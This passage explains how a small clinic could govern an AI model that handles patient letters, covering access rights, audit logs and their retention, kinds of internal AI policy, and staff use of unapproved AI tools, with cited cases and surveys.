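Access limits come first, because they work before any harm is done. The assistant should be able to fetch only what the person using it could open in the patient-record system. If it searches every file with an administrator's rights, a receptionist can use it to see records she couldn't open herself. Wolters Kluwer's *Operating in the dark* cites an IBM study in which 97% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. That figure is hard to interpret without the share among organisations that had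 no incident, which might also be high.

An access log lets someone find out afterwards who opened a record. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a case that involved no vendor or AI, a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her file at the public hospital where she worked and was being treated. She couldn't prove it because the hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations and identified the department instead of the person. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the hospital's failure to secure her file had violated her right to private life.

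Someone also has to check the access log. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 after dozens of staff had looked at a celebrity's file without good reason. The hospital logged access, but the authority found that it checked the log too rarely and didn't require a second proof of identity at login. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

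For the clinic, a useful alert might fire whenever someone asks about a patient who has had no appointment or letter in the past month. If 1% (an invented rate) of its 400 legitimate requests a day set it off, someone would have four alerts to check, which is manageable. A hospital with 100,000 requests a day would have 1,000 and would need a better rule. Someone other than the practice manager should review the alerts, since some may concern her.

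A thief using a stolen password is hard to notice because the login appears to be a colleague's. Requiring a second proof of identity stops many thieves, and alerts about logins from unfamiliar devices catch others. Limiting how many letters each account can open per day reduces the damage from the rest. With a limit of 100, a thief with one stolen account would need 120 days to open the 12,000 letters in a 30-day history.

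### When the log becomes the danger

If the clinic logged full prompts and kept them for six months, the log would hold about 72,000 patient letters (400 a day for 180 days), six times as many as under Bonn's 30-day limit. The log would also show what staff didn't know. A doctor who asks whether she has missed a diagnosis may not ask again if her employer can read the question.

The two aims conflict even within official advice. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) recommends traceability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did. But it also lists excessive retention and user profiling as threats, and its remedies include strict retention periods, selective no-log policies and replacing users' names with codes.

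The clinic can avoid most of the conflict by keeping a log of events separate from the text of prompts and answers. The event log records which account asked, when, which patient number the assistant opened and which tools it used. That is enough to catch the curious receptionist, and the clinic could keep it for the six months to a year that the CNIL has recommended for access logs. The clinic can delete the text after 30 days or never save it, but an investigator would then have no record of what the model answered. Keeping the text of flagged requests for longer would help, but it would create a small and unusually sensitive archive.

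Event logs are personal data about the staff. If the manager used them to find out who works slowly, she would repeat her original wrong, because the staff accepted the logs as a security measure. Two people should have to agree before anyone opens the logs, and they should be kept on a machine that the assistant's administrator can't alter.

### Three kinds of internal rule

Organisations usually turn these duties into rules for staff, based on where the model runs, what the data is, or what someone has checked about the tool. Many published policies mix the three. For example, CNIL's *How to Deploy Generative AI* advises organisations to favour local systems, list forbidden uses such as entering personal data, and find out what any outside provider does.

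| | By location | By class of data | By verified control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff need to know | Which assistant is local | How sensitive each text is | Which assistant suits which task |
| Who does the hard work | The IT department, mostly once | Every user, every time | The security team, repeatedly |
| May staff summarise patient letters? | Yes, on the basement server | Only where the rule admits health data | Yes, with any tool that passes |
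| May the manager rank her staff? | Yes | Only if the rule overlooks staff health notes | No, if purpose is among the checks |
| Likely failure | A "local" assistant sends text out | Someone misjudges a text | A check goes out of date |

The case for a location rule is stronger than its critics usually admit. A busy secretary can follow it, and the IT department can enforce it by blocking other assistants. It also doesn't rely on promises that customers can't check, which matters because Dragos found three hosting companies that hadn't noticed their own break-ins. For a small clinic that has a working firewall, keeps the record system's existing permissions and uses its assistant only to summarise letters, a location rule might protect nearly as well as a long list of checks, with far less effort. However, much of that protection comes from the firewall, the permissions and the assistant's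 limited task, and people forget these when the written rule is only "local".

Rules based on the class of data restrict information according to the harm a leak would do, and they still apply after a change of vendor. Harvard University's 2023 guidelines barred staff from entering confidential data, including student records and medical information, into publicly available AI tools. *Recommandations au sujet des IA génératives*, an early note from Cigref, a French association of large companies, reports that some businesses banned any use involving company data. Such rules suit organisations that handle a mixture of public and private text. In the clinic, nearly everything belongs to the most sensitive class, so the rule either forbids the assistant's main job or permits all of it. It also treats a letter the same way whether the patient's doctor or the curious receptionist is asking. Nissenbaum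 considers attempts to reduce privacy to a class of "sensitive" information "doomed to fail" for this reason.

Rules based on verified controls come closest to matching each precaution to its threat. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, gives a good example in its guide to generative AI. For sensitive information, it considers a tool more appropriate if the provider keeps no data after processing and has disabled its abuse-monitoring logs. For highly sensitive data, it favours isolated systems. It warns that abuse-monitoring logs may be kept even when the model's own retention is set to zero. It adds that when a lawyer buys an application built on another company's model, the application's maker, not the lawyer, controls the retention setting.

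These checks take expertise, and a vendor's update can invalidate the results. The Illinois criteria concern only the provider, so an organisation would have to add its own criteria on access, logging and purpose to cover the manager. A security team can do this work and give staff a short list that is almost as simple as a location rule. For example, staff could use the basement assistant for letters, and either assistant for general medical questions that include no names. The clinic has no security team, so it would have to borrow a list from a hospital or professional body, or pay someone to write one.

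### Staff who use something else

Any rule can fail because staff bypass it. In a December 2025 survey of 518 American health workers, 40% had encountered unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used them, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), which commissioned the survey and sells AI products to hospitals. One in ten had used such a tool for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. Among those who had used unapproved tools, at most about 100 people, half wanted to work faster, and about a third said they had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked a function they needed, as eMarketer reports.

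Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports a much higher figure from a Black Book Market Research survey, in which 58% of front-line staff had used generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the past month. The sample was only 136 people, and some of their employers may have allowed those tools. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI’s allure drives some users into the shadows* (2026) reports that 17% in the same survey sometimes or often entered identifiable patient data.

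Neither survey compares strict employers with lenient ones, so neither shows that strict rules cause the problem. Italy's month-long block on ChatGPT in 2023 is better evidence. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub roughly halved in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. This suggests that people who rely on an assistant will look for ways to keep using it if it is blocked, although a national ban differs from a hospital policy.

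The quality of the clinic's approved assistant probably matters more than the wording of the rule. Doctors have little reason to look elsewhere if the local model is good, but under the same location rule a poor one may lead them to put letters into personal accounts, which have the weakest terms. To find out whether its model is good enough, the clinic could compare daily totals of connections to outside assistants before and after the local one opens, as the hospital in Nancy did with its staff's use of such tools. It wouldn't need to record who made the connections.
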